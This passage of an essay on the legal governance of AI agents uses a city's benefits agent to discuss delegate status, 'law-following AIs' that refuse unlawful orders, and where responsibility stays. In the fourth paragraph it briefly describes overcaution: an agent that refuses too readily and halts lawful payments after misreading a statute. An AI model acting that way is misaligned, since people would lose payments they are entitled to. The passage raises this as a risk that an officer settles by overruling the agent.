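More radically, the law could recognise the agent as a delegate with its own authority and duties. The rule against sub-delegation could then apply to its helpers, and courts could ask whether it had exceeded its powers, as they do with an official. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related proposal for "law-following AIs". These would be legal actors, capable of having duties, without being legal persons. They would refuse unlawful orders, even from the people they work for.

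The best objection is that AI agents can't be penalised as human agents can. In Riedl and Desai's courier example, a human agent who spends $150 instead of the authorised $100 may have to pay the extra $50. Human agents can also face criminal penalties, but software can't face either consequence. The scholar Noam Kolt, whose work the review summarises, doubts that the rewards and penalties that keep human agents in line would work on AI agents.

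If an agent with no assets were the only party responsible, Maria would get nothing. If the city had to pay anyway, she would get no extra money from the agent's legal status, and the city's lawyers could use it to make a better version of the argument that Air Canada lost with. Even a sympathetic court might spend months deciding whether the agent had acted within its authority before considering her rent. The status also fits poorly with existing law, since a legal agent has to consent to act for somebody else.

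The duty to refuse unlawful orders is worth keeping for an agent, even without the status. It would restore some of the protection that a city loses when it replaces staff who might object. If a manager told the agent to treat every unanswered email as a refusal, the agent could decline and report the instruction to the director. The city can ask for this behaviour when it buys the system and test for it before use. An agent that refuses too readily could stop lawful payments because it misread the statute, so an officer should be able to settle the disagreement and record why.

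A human or a legal entity then remains responsible at every stage. The city answers to Maria for what the agent does, even if the agent exceeds its mandate. Within the city, the director answers for granting that mandate, choosing its limits and responding when something goes wrong. Caputo uses the term "responsibility scrutability" for whether outsiders can identify the official or institution behind an action. The city could make this possible at little cost by publishing the mandate and printing the director's office and a phone number on every letter the agent sends.
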